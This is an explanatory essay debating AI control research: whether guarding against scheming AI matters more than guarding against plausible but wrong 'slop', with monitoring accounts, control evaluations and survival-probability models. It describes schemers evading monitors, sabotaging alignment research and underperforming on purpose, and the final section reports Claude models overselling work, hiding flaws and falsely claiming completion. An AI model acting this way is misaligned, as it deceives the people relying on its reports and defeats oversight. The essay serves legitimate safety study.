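# Does AI control guard against the wrong failure, and does it create false confidence?

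## What does AI control promise, and what does it leave out?

AI control is an approach to AI safety that aims to prevent unacceptable outcomes even if an AI is misaligned and tries to defeat the measures around it. People usually contrast it with alignment, which means making an AI's aims and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. AXRP's *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt* (2024), an interview with two of the approach's main proponents, opens by distinguishing AIs that do not want to take over the world (alignment) from AIs that could not do so if they tried (control). The distinction predates the term "AI control". According to Transformer's *What I learned roleplaying as a rogue AI*, a report from a conference on the subject, the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, under the labels "motivation selection" and "capability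 control".

Control researchers mostly picture a misaligned AI as a schemer, meaning one that deliberately deceives its overseers to gain or keep power for its own aims. A schemer might behave well whenever it suspects a test, or do a job badly on purpose while seeming to do it well.

Suppose a company asks an AI agent in its research department to test which of two methods for training its next model produces the more honest one. The agent writes the test code, runs the comparison and reports the winner. If the agent is scheming, it might prefer a dishonest successor, rig the comparison in a part of the code that nobody reads closely, and report that the worse method won. Alignment work would try to give the company an agent that doesn't want to do this. Control work would assume that the agent does want to, and would limit what it can reach and have other systems and people check what it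 does, so that a rigged comparison fails or is discovered. An agent that isn't scheming could also make a mistake in the comparison and report the flawed result with confidence. Researchers call this kind of output slop, meaning work that looks sound at first sight but is wrong or useless, whether or not anyone intended to deceive.

Companies already give agents work like this. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes agents doing a growing share of the coding inside the leading laboratories, with light human oversight between steps and access to research pipelines and potentially to the systems that train and evaluate future models.

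### The claim

The founding statement of AI control is *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation headed by Buck Shlegeris. It argues that laboratories should adopt safety measures good enough to prevent unacceptable outcomes even when a misaligned AI is deliberately trying to defeat them. It also claims that laboratories can meet this standard for early transformative AI without any fundamental research breakthrough. Early transformative AI means the first systems, roughly at human level, that are what Redwood calls "transformatively useful", or able to substantially reduce the risk from later AIs, probably by speeding up research and some other tasks by a large factor, perhaps thirty.

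Redwood argues that control is feasible because there should be a period when AIs are dangerous and very useful, but a careful company can still control them. An AI that can speed up safety research thirtyfold needs broad knowledge, the ability to plan and to write software, and an understanding of its own situation. Redwood thinks these abilities are also enough to make the AI very dangerous if nobody takes countermeasures, but not enough to make it uncontrollable. To be uncontrollable, it would have to be what Redwood calls "qualitatively wildly superhuman" in one of a few troublesome fields, chiefly hacking, persuasion and the manipulation of scientific results. The most valuable uses of AI do not seem to require such skill.

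Redwood supports this by considering the schemer's position. The AI cannot tell whether an opportunity is real or staged, and staged ones will far outnumber real ones. It has little chance to practise, since a failed attempt may expose it. Unlike a human spy, it has no time away from its work to think. It also may not know which other AIs would join in.

Redwood acknowledges that this belief is hard to justify briefly. Each technique its researchers have considered has conditions under which an AI could defeat it, and their optimism comes mostly from having thought through many cases. When they made the argument, their experimental support came from one simple programming setting. The case also relies on weaker AIs that a company can trust to help watch the stronger ones. Redwood was confident that GPT-4 was not scheming, and says it would be much more pessimistic if every model smarter than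 GPT-3 were colluding against its overseers.

### The factor that control works on

Shlegeris (2024), in the talk *AI Control*, put the idea into a line of probability theory:

P(doom and scheming) = P(scheming) × P(doom | scheming)

"Doom" here means whatever catastrophe the listener has in mind, which need not be everyone dying. The left side is the chance that an AI is scheming and a catastrophe follows. On the right, the first factor is the chance that the AI is scheming, and the second is the chance of catastrophe if it is. Alignment research, where it bears on scheming, tries to lower the first factor, while control tries to lower only the second.

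Shlegeris's rough personal estimates for the first factor were 20% for AIs that could make AI research and development ten times faster, 35% for AIs that could make top human experts obsolete on all tasks, and 55% for AIs built with about a million times more effective computing power than the second group. He thought most of the danger lay in the second and third groups, and he offered control as a remedy for the second.

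Shlegeris guesses that cutting the risk from such models tenfold would be about as annoying for a company as being "pretty secure", which he calls very annoying but not unprecedented. Suppose the chance that such an AI is scheming is his 35%, and that a scheming AI would cause a catastrophe 40% of the time if nobody controlled it, a figure invented for illustration. The risk of a catastrophe from scheming is then 14%. A tenfold cut lowers the 40% to 4% and the overall risk to 1.4%, but the chance that the AI is scheming stays at 35%.

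The equation covers only catastrophes that involve scheming. The whole risk from an AI has another part:

P(doom) = P(doom and scheming) + P(doom and no scheming)

Perfect control of schemers would reduce the first term to zero but could leave the second unchanged. Shlegeris grants that AI brings many other risks, but he considers scheming the main source of catastrophic risk because, unlike the others, it involves AIs that hide the problem and sabotage attempts to find it. Much of the dispute over control is about whether he is right about the relative size of the two terms, which is an empirical question.

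### Asking what the AI can do

To check whether control has lowered the second factor, a company can run a control evaluation, which tests whether safety measures would hold if the AI were trying to defeat them. The company first decides which of its models might be capable of scheming and treats those as untrusted. A red team, meaning people or models assigned to play the adversary, then looks for strategies by which an untrusted model could cause an unacceptable outcome despite the safeguards, and trains the model to carry them out as well as it can. From the results, the company estimates how likely disaster would be if the model did pursue those strategies. Redwood Research counts catching the AI in the act as a success for the defence, because it expects that a company that had done so would be far more likely to stop until it had a credible solution.

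This procedure doesn't require anyone to find out the AI's motives, which its advocates regard as its chief attraction. A model that behaves well in a test of motives may be well-meaning or may only be trying to appear so, and a clever enough schemer would give the same answers as an honest model. Redwood holds that known techniques cannot settle which of the two a company has. It is easier to test whether a model can get a harmful piece of work past a given set of checks. Shlegeris's explanation is that machine learning has no good way to predict what motives training will instil, but it has a direct way to draw out an ability, which is to train the model on the task and see how well it does.

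He compares AI control to protecting a company against insider threats. A large company cannot guarantee that it will never hire a spy, so it makes sure that one compromised employee cannot read customers' mail. Google has done this for years, and he thinks it has worked reasonably well.

A control evaluation is informative only if the red team finds attacks at least as good as the ones the AI would find, and the AI cannot hide its abilities while the company measures them. Redwood expects both conditions to hold for early transformative AI, because the red team has more time, can fail and try again, and knows more about the defences. This expectation depends partly on the AI doing its long reasoning in text that people can read, which may be becoming less reliable. The British government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that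 several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

Deciding which models to distrust is also hard. When a listener asked Shlegeris where to draw the line, he said this was the question he had the worst answer to. His provisional rule was to stop trusting a model once it could plan how to get around safety measures as well as a reasonably informed person with three minutes to think.

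### What the advocates concede

Hardly anyone who works on control offers it as a replacement for alignment. Redwood Research would strongly prefer companies to have both, so that a scheming AI could cause a catastrophe only if both failed. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, answers no in his essay *Should we control AI instead of aligning it?*, but he accepts control as an extra safeguard in case models are less aligned than their makers believe. There is less agreement on how much investment control deserves. Redwood thought it deserved at least about as much as alignment. A defender of control, replying to the essay *The Case Against AI Control Research*, claimed only that the critic had given no good reason to put it below about 20% of safety research.

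Leike also lists another reason for control, which is that it would let developers use models that are not sufficiently aligned, for instance to get alignment research done sooner. Critics have seized on this idea. Redwood goes further and allows that in some circumstances, such as when doing nothing carries a massive risk, a company should deploy under control a model it knows to be catastrophically misaligned. People who worry that control will encourage reckless deployment can therefore cite its advocates in support.

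Redwood expects that control methods will not be able to keep superintelligence safe, meaning AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. These methods depend on a modest gap in capability between the AI and its trusted overseers, whether people or weaker AIs. Once the gap is wide enough, the overseers cannot understand what they are checking and the red team cannot anticipate the AI's attacks. Shlegeris guesses that control will be "totally useless" at that point. *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (Carlsmith, 2025) is sympathetic to the approach and similarly concludes that restricting what AIs can do is most promising for earlier systems, and that we will probably also need a mature science of AI motivations by the time anyone builds full superintelligence.

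Control is therefore a plan for a limited period, which may be short. Redwood Research thinks that if companies push ahead as fast as they can, the first uncontrollable AI could well arrive six months or a year after the first controllable, very useful one. It hopes that companies will hold back, and argues that this need not delay safety research much. Suppose that making all earlier safety work obsolete would take thirty years of unaided research, and that setting up the safeguards takes three months. An AI that speeds up research thirtyfold would finish in a year and three months, including setup. An AI that speeds it up three-thousandfold would do the research in a few days, but setup would still take three months, and the company would be using a far more dangerous system.

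Redwood, a proponent of AI control, also doubts how well control evaluations measure risk. If an evaluation directly yielded less than a 1% chance of catastrophe from a scheming AI, Redwood would put the real figure at more like 5% to 20%, because the evaluation itself may have failed. People using a technical report to decide whether to deploy an AI could easily overlook this large correction.

### Adoption by 2026

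For its first couple of years, AI control existed mainly in papers, blog posts and a few dedicated teams. FAR.AI's *ControlConf 2026* (2026), an account of an April 2026 conference of 200 researchers, engineers and policy specialists, describes more recent work at AI companies. OpenAI reported that it was monitoring the traffic of its internal coding agents and had seen no scheming, though it was detecting other kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic and Meta had begun to include sabotage tests in the documents they publish with new models. David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, with substantial access to its staff and systems.

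Google DeepMind followed in June with a control roadmap. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) presents alignment as a primary defence and control as an additional layer that treats the company's own agents as potentially misaligned. Flynn, who leads security at the company, said in *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI agents* (Kahn, 2026) that the work was "pretty far underway" and that some of it was already in production. By the end of October, OpenAI had published *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), which describes a layered system meant to let people intervene before an incident escalates.

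These are mostly the companies' own accounts, and they are better evidence that monitoring exists than that it would stop a determined adversary. In June, Help Net Security noted that OpenAI and Anthropic both reviewed their internal coding agents after a session had ended. At Anthropic, the risk score could arrive after colleagues had already merged the code.

AI control is built around schemers, but Shah and Flynn report that most of the events their prototype monitor flagged across a million coding tasks involved no adversarial intent. Often the agent had misunderstood its task or been overeager to reach the user's goal. This is some evidence about present systems but weaker evidence about future ones, since a capable schemer would try to avoid being flagged. Shah also told Kahn that an agent could do harm by presenting flawed results and hiding the flaws, which DeepMind's researchers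 rank among the hardest things to detect. An honest agent that had not noticed the flaws in its results could lead users to the same wrong conclusion.

Critics raise three objections to AI control. John Wentworth argues in *The Case Against AI Control Research* that it guards against the wrong failure, because early transformative AI is more likely to lead to disaster through work that only looks right than through scheming. A second objection is that control encourages developers to deploy systems they should not, and may suppress the small accidents that would have warned them. The third is that when a company passes a control evaluation, both the company and the public that hears of it may become more confident in the system's safety than the test can justify.

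## Is scheming by early AI the main danger, or is it work that only looks right?

In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (January 2025), alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that deliberate scheming by early transformative AI is a small part of the risk that AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity, so research aimed only at that part cannot reduce the total by much. As Shlegeris remarked in the comments, Wentworth argues that control is unhelpful but does not argue that it is intractable.

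### Wentworth's argument

Wentworth starts from a model he calls oversimplified, in which the two stages of AI development that matter are early transformative AI and then superintelligence. He expects superintelligence to kill or disempower everyone unless somebody has already solved some technical alignment problems. Nobody knows how to solve them yet, and he thinks they are hard.

As Wentworth understands it, the hope behind control is that early AI can solve the problem of aligning later, stronger AI, so people only need to make the early AI safe enough to use. Shlegeris had argued that scheming deserves priority because it is the main plausible source of catastrophe from the first AIs that are extremely useful or substantially misaligned. Wentworth answers that if humanity dies, a later and stronger system will probably be the cause. He therefore thinks the early AI's most important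 failure would be leaving the alignment of that later system unsolved.

He says many researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe between 2% and 20% because that is how likely they think early AI is to scheme successfully. He finds this range "pretty sensible" for successful early scheming, but thinks most of the danger comes from other sources.

Wentworth then extrapolates from how the leading companies behave today to describe what he considers the median route to disaster, which requires no deception by anyone, including the AI. A company builds early transformative AI and notices that the AI can greatly speed up research. The alignment team sets it to work on aligning superintelligence, and it produces slop. The team has only worked on near-term systems, and it cannot test the proposal on a superintelligence without risking everyone's life. The proposal looks fine, so the team believes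 it has a solution. The company implements it and lets its AI improve itself further. By the time anyone discovers the mistake, if anyone does, it is too late.

He illustrates this with a screenshot of AI-generated pictures of "baby peacocks", tiny birds with fanned-out tails. Real peacock chicks look nothing like this, but a person who has never seen one can't easily know that unless somebody checks a real bird. Nobody will be able to make the same kind of check on a real superintelligence before having to align it.

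Wentworth adds seven variants that he thinks account for much of the remaining probability. Three of them concern the company. It may never ask its alignment team, if it has one, to work on superintelligence. Its leaders may ask, but mainly want the project to look safe. Or they may ask in good faith, but their large, clumsy organisation implements a simplified version of the team's solution, and that version doesn't work.

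In the other four cases, the research goes wrong. The AI may be sycophantic and supply clever arguments for the team's favourite ideas. The team may ask the AI to attack its own proposal, or to prove that it will work, and get arguments with a subtle but fatal gap, because convincing these particular researchers is easier than solving the problem. Someone may probe the AI and conclude that it is not scheming, but its answers could still be wrong. Or a researcher may devise a test to tell real solutions from ones that only look right, but end up measuring something else.

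Control researchers mostly do not expect work on early AI to teach people things they can use on superintelligence. Wentworth doubts that current methods would survive even fairly small changes in how AI works. He imagines a reasoning model scaled up until its written "thoughts" resemble the records of a whole society. Nobody could read them all, and spot checks would help little because the meaning of each passage would depend on its context. Some of the thoughts would probably be about deception even if the system as a whole were well aligned. They would also be a poor guide to what the system did, much as a charity can talk constantly about reducing poverty and have quite different effects.

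He thinks the hope still fails with more stages. If several generations of AI come before superintelligence, the last of them has to solve the alignment of superintelligence, the generation before has to get it to do so, and so on back to the people who build the first. Making each generation harmless would not be enough, because each also has to pass on a real solution to the next, and a convincing false one at any stage could be fatal.

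This argument depends mostly on the premise that superintelligence is lethal by default and very hard to align, which Wentworth states but does not defend. Someone who thinks that aligning superintelligence will be fairly easy, or that governments will stop companies from building it, will attribute a larger share of the total risk to the early stage and so consider control more important.

### Failures of leadership

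One commenter objected that no technical research could fix the three variants that concern the company, because greedy or reckless executives would defeat any safety programme. The commenter added that the four research failures would defeat every other kind of safety research too, and so saw no reason to single out control.

Wentworth replied that technical research can have a huge effect on how organisations behave. When people understand a field as well as they understand electrical engineering, executives can easily use the knowledge, regulators can write rules from it, and average researchers can work in it without fooling themselves. But someone has to reach a deep and correct understanding first. He accepted that several other branches of AI safety have the same problems to some extent. The commenter still disagreed, arguing that almost nobody expects to understand the first transformative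 AIs that well, and that a leader who never asks the alignment team for help wouldn't start asking just because the science had improved.

Wentworth's reply is more convincing for a company that garbles a good solution than for one whose leaders want only the appearance of safety. If the problem is a lack of deep understanding, his criticism also applies to much of the alignment research that companies do on today's models, and moving people from control to that work would gain little.

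### Does scheming make slop worse?

Shlegeris called the essay a reasonable account of control's main limitations, but replied that it gave no convincing reason to put control below about 20% of safety research. His main reason is that stopping early AIs from escaping or massively sabotaging research seems "quite robustly good", and he thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who would ignore the problem. He admits he has not justified any figure in detail. That would require forecasting, for instance, whether escaped AIs might push developers into building an uncontrollable superintelligence when they would otherwise have held back.

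A scheming AI could also cause the failure Wentworth fears by deliberately giving the alignment team work that looks right but is wrong. Shlegeris counts getting useful research out of a scheming AI as part of control. Redwood had mostly studied how to prevent sudden, concentrated catastrophes because they are technically simpler, and Shlegeris hoped it would do more on research sabotage.

Commenters disagreed about whether a schemer would target safety research. One thought it would, and added that capabilities research is harder to sabotage because its results are easier to measure. Another pointed out that a future superintelligence might be as dangerous to today's AIs as to people, so a schemer that couldn't align its successor with itself might not want to speed up that successor's development.

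Shlegeris also said that Wentworth's position seemed to require that it would not matter if huge numbers of AIs as able as the mathematician John von Neumann were scheming against their makers, which struck him as crazy. Wentworth answered that this situation might never arise, for several reasons. The AIs that decide the outcome may come before there are large numbers of AIs that able. Reading the AIs' reasoning may still be enough. They may not scheme by default, or may fail to cooperate with one another. The future may also be too strange for this scenario to apply. He thinks these possibilities together are far more likely than the standard scheming story. He added that if slop and scheming both continue at roughly their present levels, slop will be by far the bigger obstacle to using AI for alignment.

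Current evidence gives him some support, since most of the events that Google DeepMind's prototype monitor flagged involved no adversarial intent. But his forecast depends on scheming staying near its current level as AIs improve, which control researchers doubt. The AI Security Institute has also found that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor, so it is less safe to assume that people can keep relying on an AI's written reasoning.

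The two men then argued over an example. Suppose someone asks an AI for a number that would take a person eight hours to work out, and worries that the AI will occasionally lie. Shlegeris suggested asking for its reasoning, then asking the question again in a different form. To lie undetected, the AI would have to invent consistent explanations that led to the same wrong number, and he thought even von Neumann would have substantial trouble doing that.

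Wentworth thought this would be easy. A typical lie would contain a subtle mistake that anyone might naturally make, or repeat something that most experts wrongly believe, so it could turn up in both answers in a way that a random number would not. Greenblatt asked whether he meant that such a mistake is almost always available, or that false answers would beat true ones in important cases even without scheming, so that a hostile AI would make little difference. Wentworth meant the second. Shlegeris strongly disagreed that the problem would be very hard to mostly solve. Wentworth said he was claiming only that it would take more than asking twice.

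If Wentworth is right, a company that learned to detect persuasive but unintentional errors would also have dealt with much of the danger from schemers. The exception would be a schemer that did excellent work nearly all the time and saved its errors for the few decisions that mattered most, since tests of average quality would barely register them.

Eight months after the essay, Wentworth explained in the comments why he had not answered Shlegeris's main reply. He thought Shlegeris had essentially conceded the limitations and said that scheming still seemed intuitively important. Wentworth expects scheming by early AI to be unlikely, or easy to fix compared with other problems, while Shlegeris expects the opposite. Wentworth wrote that they had identified the crux of their disagreement but had not debated it.

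### Handing the problem to trustworthy AIs

Wentworth's argument assumes that the early stage has to end with a solution to aligning superintelligence. Greenblatt has the more modest goal of building AIs capable enough to make every human safety researcher obsolete but still short of superintelligence. These AIs would have to be wise, competent at hard, open-ended tasks, and loyal to human interests when doing them. People could then leave the alignment of stronger systems to them.

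Greenblatt proposed this in reply to a commenter who thought control would be worth little unless early AIs could invent new research agendas, because unaided people are nowhere near aligning superintelligence. He agreed that the AIs might need to find novel breakthroughs, but thought people could make trustworthy AIs of this limited kind substantially more likely without new agendas. The commenter conceded that the narrower goal made things look much better and withdrew some of the objection, but was still nervous about trusting any AI enough to stop monitoring it. To the commenter, the measures that would justify that much trust seemed to be the ones with the most open questions.

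If this is the goal, scheming becomes central again. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* attributes a large fraction of the difficulty of such a handover to avoiding schemers, then sets that problem aside to discuss the rest. It also warns that a rushed handover would be difficult and that having more time for safety work would be much better. *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* gives the example of an AI that decides to do its six-month tasks safely and to defect once it is responsible for creating its successor. In the essay's view, such reasoning might be detectable, and detecting or avoiding it is the main problem left for people to solve.

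*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (February 2025) directly answers the worry about slop. Its author imagines testing a research agent that points out an unquestionable error in his thinking and then offers twenty more. With such an agent, he would stop worrying about sloppy research and start worrying about whether he could trust the agent. But he admits that an AI trained on easy tasks may not do as well on hard ones, and that the people grading its work may pass on their biases. Either problem could produce the agent Wentworth describes, which does impressive work where people can check it but is unreliable elsewhere.

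Greenblatt's plan therefore reduces Wentworth's problem but doesn't remove it. A company would still have to judge whether the AIs are wise and competent enough to take over, and it could get this wrong in the same way that it could accept a false solution to aligning superintelligence. It would at least be judging systems it already had and could test at length.

Ten months before Wentworth's essay, Greenblatt discussed what to do with controlled AIs in *How useful is "AI Control" as a framing on AI X-Risk?* (habryka, 2024), a dialogue with habryka on the forum LessWrong. In it, habryka observed that getting useful work out of misaligned AIs is not yet a way to survive, and that by default control will fail as the AIs become more capable. He saw three uses for controlled AIs that might change this. They could help people find a full plan for alignment, do some specific task that makes much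 smarter systems controllable, or make it easier for the world to agree on caution, for instance by producing frightening demonstrations.

Greenblatt accepted the summary and offered a similar list, which included a route that would not need superintelligence. In it, a company could use human-level AIs to get most of what people want from AI, such as a lot of money, and then work with governments to keep anyone from building stronger systems for a long time. He thought every option would leave some problems for later AIs to solve. He also argued that it is hard for researchers today to compete with future ones, who will have powerful AIs to help them and can do later whatever would be useful now.

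habryka found this reasoning alarming. He wanted "huge warning flags" on any plan that amounts to building very powerful AIs first and deciding what to do with them afterwards. Greenblatt agreed that companies should have a plan and should already be trying out the work they mean to give the AIs.

habryka had other worries about control itself. He expected a company that trained its AI against failed escape attempts to end up with a more skilful deceiver, and he feared that people who worked with schemers every day would find their own thinking about alignment under attack. Greenblatt was less worried about the training, since a company could train a separate monitor to report escape attempts without training the AI on them. He took the danger to people's thinking seriously, but expected a company to be able to detect such manipulation.

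The longest part of the discussion in *How useful is “AI Control” as a framing on AI X-Risk?* was about whether a company could get good work on long tasks from a scheming AI that did not want to provide it. Greenblatt was about 70% confident that training would basically work, even on an AI whose reasoning people could not read, if the company had about 10,000 suitable examples. habryka thought that a clever enough AI would underperform and avoid giving the training anything to correct. They ran out of time and put off discussing exactly what the controlled AIs would do and whether it would be enough.

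### Putting numbers on the two stages

A commenter on Wentworth's essay tried his two-stage model with invented figures. If p1 is the chance of surviving the early stage and p2 the chance of surviving the later one, then

P(survival) = p1 × p2

The commenter set the early risk at 10% and the later risk at 99%, so p1 = 0.9, p2 = 0.01, and the total chance of survival is 0.9%. If a billion dollars spent on control halved the early risk to 5%, the total would rise to 0.95%. If the same sum spent on alignment instead cut the later risk from 99% to 98%, the total would rise to 1.8%.

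The commenter concluded that alignment and control spending are both excellent value, and that the model isn't an argument against control. This is reasonable if there is enough money for both. But a billion spent on alignment adds 0.9 percentage points, compared with 0.05 for control, so someone with only one billion to spend should follow Wentworth and spend it on alignment.

Each of these purchases roughly doubles the odds of surviving a stage, meaning the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. If the chance of surviving is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and doubling them gives a new chance of 2p/(1 + p). Total survival therefore rises by the fraction

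2/(1 + p) − 1 = (1 − p)/(1 + p)

At p1 = 0.9, doubling the early odds raises total survival by 5.3%. The table compares this with doubling the later odds, for three values of p2.

| Chance of surviving the later stage (p2) | Total survival | Gain from doubling the later odds | How many times the gain from control | Total survival with perfect control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9% | 98% | 18.6 | 1% |
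| 0.5 | 45% | 33% | 6.3 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 5.3% | 1 | 90% |

If the early risk is 10%, even perfect control can raise the total chance of survival by only a ninth. Over the range of early risk that Wentworth finds sensible, the largest possible relative gain runs from about 2% (for a 2% risk) to 25% (for a 20% risk). In percentage points, perfect control of a 10% early risk adds only 0.1 if the chance of surviving the later stage is 1%, but 5 if that chance is 50%. People who are pessimistic about superintelligence will therefore see little point in surviving the early stage, while people who give the later stage roughly even odds have good reason to want control.

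The calculation assumes that doubling the odds takes the same effort at either stage. This is doubtful, because Redwood Research holds that companies can achieve control without a fundamental breakthrough, while nobody knows how to align superintelligence. With p2 at 0.5, control would be the better use of effort if doubling the early odds took less than about a sixth of the effort needed to double the later ones. With p2 at 0.01, it would have to take less than about a nineteenth.

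The model also treats the stages as independent, which they are not if early schemers sabotage the research that is meant to make the later stage safe. Suppose that early AIs scheme with a probability of 30%, and that a third of these cases end in immediate catastrophe, which keeps the early risk at 10%. In the other scheming cases the AIs quietly sabotage alignment research, and the chance of surviving the later stage falls from 50% to 10%. These figures are again only for illustration. Total survival is

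0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 2/3 × 0.1 = 37%

If control halved the immediate catastrophes and also stopped the sabotage, the total would rise by 28%, to 47.5%. Alignment work that doubled the later odds, both with and without sabotage, would raise it by 36%, to about 50%. That is only about 1.3 times the gain from control, compared with six times in the case without sabotage. If the later chances were 1% without sabotage and 0.2% with it, alignment work would still gain about three and a half times as much as control.

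The case for devoting a large share of safety work to control is therefore much stronger if control can protect research from subtle sabotage as well as prevent escapes and sudden disasters. By Shlegeris's own account, Redwood had studied this kind of sabotage less than the other risks when he replied to Wentworth.

### How much of the research effort?

Researchers were debating how to divide safety work between control and alignment before Wentworth's essay. In October 2024 Xu, in *Mark Xu's Shortform*, urged his fellow alignment researchers to think hard about switching to control. He reasoned that people should move between the fields until one more unit of research in either would reduce the risk by the same amount, and he guessed that this would happen near an even split among his readers. Greenblatt, in the same discussion, guessed that a smaller share should go to black-box control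 research, which judges a model by its behaviour and abilities without relying on its internals. He suggested about 20% of all safety work, and perhaps 30% of the safety work at AI companies.

Wentworth accused Xu of an "epsilon fallacy", meaning adding up small contributions to a problem that a few large factors decide. He noted that Xu had called control tractable and neglected but had not called it important. Xu replied that effort should go where it reduces the risk fastest, which need not be where the risk is largest. He added that people can also go wrong by taking any chance, however slim, to reduce a very large risk. He doubted that anyone could find the bottleneck in such an uncertain project just by thinking about it. Wentworth believed there was already enough information to do so.

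In the two-stage model, Xu's and Wentworth's rules mostly agree. The chance of survival is the product of the chances of getting through each stage, so the same improvement in the odds helps most at the weaker stage. Under Xu's rule, people should therefore work on Wentworth's bottleneck unless progress there takes much more effort. They still disagree about whether anyone knows how to make progress on aligning superintelligence, which the model cannot settle.

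The distinction between alignment and control research is also uncertain. Rohin Shah told Xu that much research, such as work on understanding what happens inside a model, could serve either goal, and that dividing researchers between the two therefore makes limited sense.

*I think alignment work is more promising than control work* estimates that 5% to 6% of technical safety researchers work on control and 20% to 25%, about four times as many, on something that broadly counts as alignment. Its author would prefer a ratio of alignment to control researchers closer to eight to one. He argues that an AI able to take over if no one took special precautions is already very capable, so each improvement in control has to work against an even more capable AI. Alignment researchers struggle with training methods and data, which aren't adversarial. He also thinks a controlled but misaligned AI might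 still produce slop.

One commenter replied that control becomes useful well before any AI could take over, because weaker schemers could already sabotage alignment research or set up unmonitored copies of themselves. Another preferred a ratio of three or four to one, partly because AI companies have commercial reasons to pay for some kinds of alignment work anyway.

These proposals are closer than they sound. The author wants alignment to grow at the expense of fields other than control, so he could reach an eight-to-one ratio of alignment to control while control stays at its present 5% or 6%. By the same estimate of current staffing, control would have to more than triple its share to reach Shlegeris's 20%.

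## How often does AI work look better than it is, and can reviewers tell?

Wentworth expects that an AI that could greatly speed up research would still produce slop if a company asked it to align superintelligence. The same AI could do both if people can check its work much better in some fields than in others.

Companies train AIs partly by reinforcement learning, in which the AI attempts a task many times, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes the AI more likely to do whatever scored well. If a program can check every step of a mathematical proof, only correct proofs score well. But when the AI has to explain how to make a superintelligence safe, a wrong answer that persuades the evaluators scores as well as a right one. *The Case Against AI Control Research* argues that persuasive wrong answers are also usually easier to find. An AI trained in both fields could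 therefore make real breakthroughs in mathematics while producing slop in alignment.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) add in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that training on human approval removes the mistakes evaluators notice, so those left in the finished work are mostly ones reviewers tend to miss. An AI may also make mistakes that no human researcher would make, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model, and reviewers may not think to look for them.

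### The best of a hundred outputs

A simple calculation illustrates how much this can matter. All the figures in it are invented. Suppose that

score = quality + reviewer error

Quality and error each follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero, and neither depends on the other. Quality has a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 1. The error's standard deviation, σ, is small when work is easy to check and large when it is hard to check.

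An AI produces 100 outputs, and the company keeps the one with the highest score. On average, the highest of 100 such scores lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + σ²), and on average only a fraction 1/(1 + σ²) of a high score comes from quality. The winning output therefore has

average score ≈ 2.5 × √(1 + σ²)

average quality ≈ 2.5 ÷ √(1 + σ²)

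The table gives the results for two sizes of error. It also includes the case where the AI produces 10,000 outputs, in which the highest score is about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean.

| Reviewer error (σ) | Number of outputs | Winner's score | Winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 100 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 8.6 | 1.7 |

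With the larger error, the winning output scores twice as high but is half as good. Someone who saw only the scores would think the AI was better in the field where its work was worse. Producing more outputs improves quality somewhat. But with an error of 2, going from 100 to 10,000 outputs raises the quality by 0.6 and the score by 3, so reviewers see five times as much improvement as there is.

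The calculation makes the optimistic assumption that error does not depend on quality. Outputs that cheat may impress reviewers more while achieving less. If the error has a standard deviation of 2 and its correlation with quality is below −0.5, the highest-scoring output will on average be worse than one picked at random. If the standard deviation is 0.5, this cannot happen at any correlation.

### Evaluation failures and sabotage

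This calculation doesn't assume that the AI wants anything. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), separates such failures of evaluation from deliberate sabotage. He asks why a company might fail to get research as good as a top human expert's from an AI that can produce it and isn't scheming. The AI may cater to the evaluators' biases, or it may cheat, for instance by getting around the tests meant to check its code. The evaluators may also not know how to judge its output.

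A scheming AI would make all this harder. It could hold back good research and deliberately do worse work on safety than in other fields, so its success in biology would no longer be a good sign for its alignment research. Checks that catch honest mistakes may also miss mistakes the AI has hidden.

Carlsmith gives the example of a manager who reviews an employee's code. The review may catch any accidental bug but miss one the employee deliberately hid. This is good enough if the manager has other reasons to believe the employee isn't hiding anything. Reviewers of human research usually have such reasons, because they can assume a colleague is mostly trying to do good work. Reviewers know much less about what an AI is trying to do, so they have to rely more on the work itself.

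He also divides research into three kinds by how people judge it, and alignment includes all three. In what he calls "number go up" fields, people judge work by whether a clear measurement improves. In normal science, experts interpret experiments and decide which ones are worth doing, but new data or mathematical proof can correct them. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people mostly have to rely on thinking about the question, and their record of reaching agreement is much weaker.

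### One researcher's experience with Claude

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Greenblatt describes working with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He found that they often oversold their work, played down problems and claimed to have finished when they had not. Their ability to make their work look good seemed to be improving faster than their ability to do it, especially where the work was hard to check.

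In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program ran tasks so that they could be interrupted partway through. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they tested had changed. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had made the conversion, it said it had not.

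Another time, AIs built him a set of questions that should have taken several steps to answer, but the wording of each question gave away the result of one step. When he asked to see some of the data, the AI showed him a neatly formatted sample and mentioned no problem. It named the flaw immediately when he asked whether there were any issues.

Greenblatt calls this tendency apparent-success-seeking, because the AI tries to make its work seem successful, possibly at the expense of actually succeeding. He suspects it is a jumble of habits that scored well in training, mainly because the graders could not judge hard tasks properly. He doesn't think it shows a coherent aim or intentional sabotage. The tendency resembles the behavior of a fitness seeker, Mallen's term for an AI that mostly cares about scoring well on its current task.

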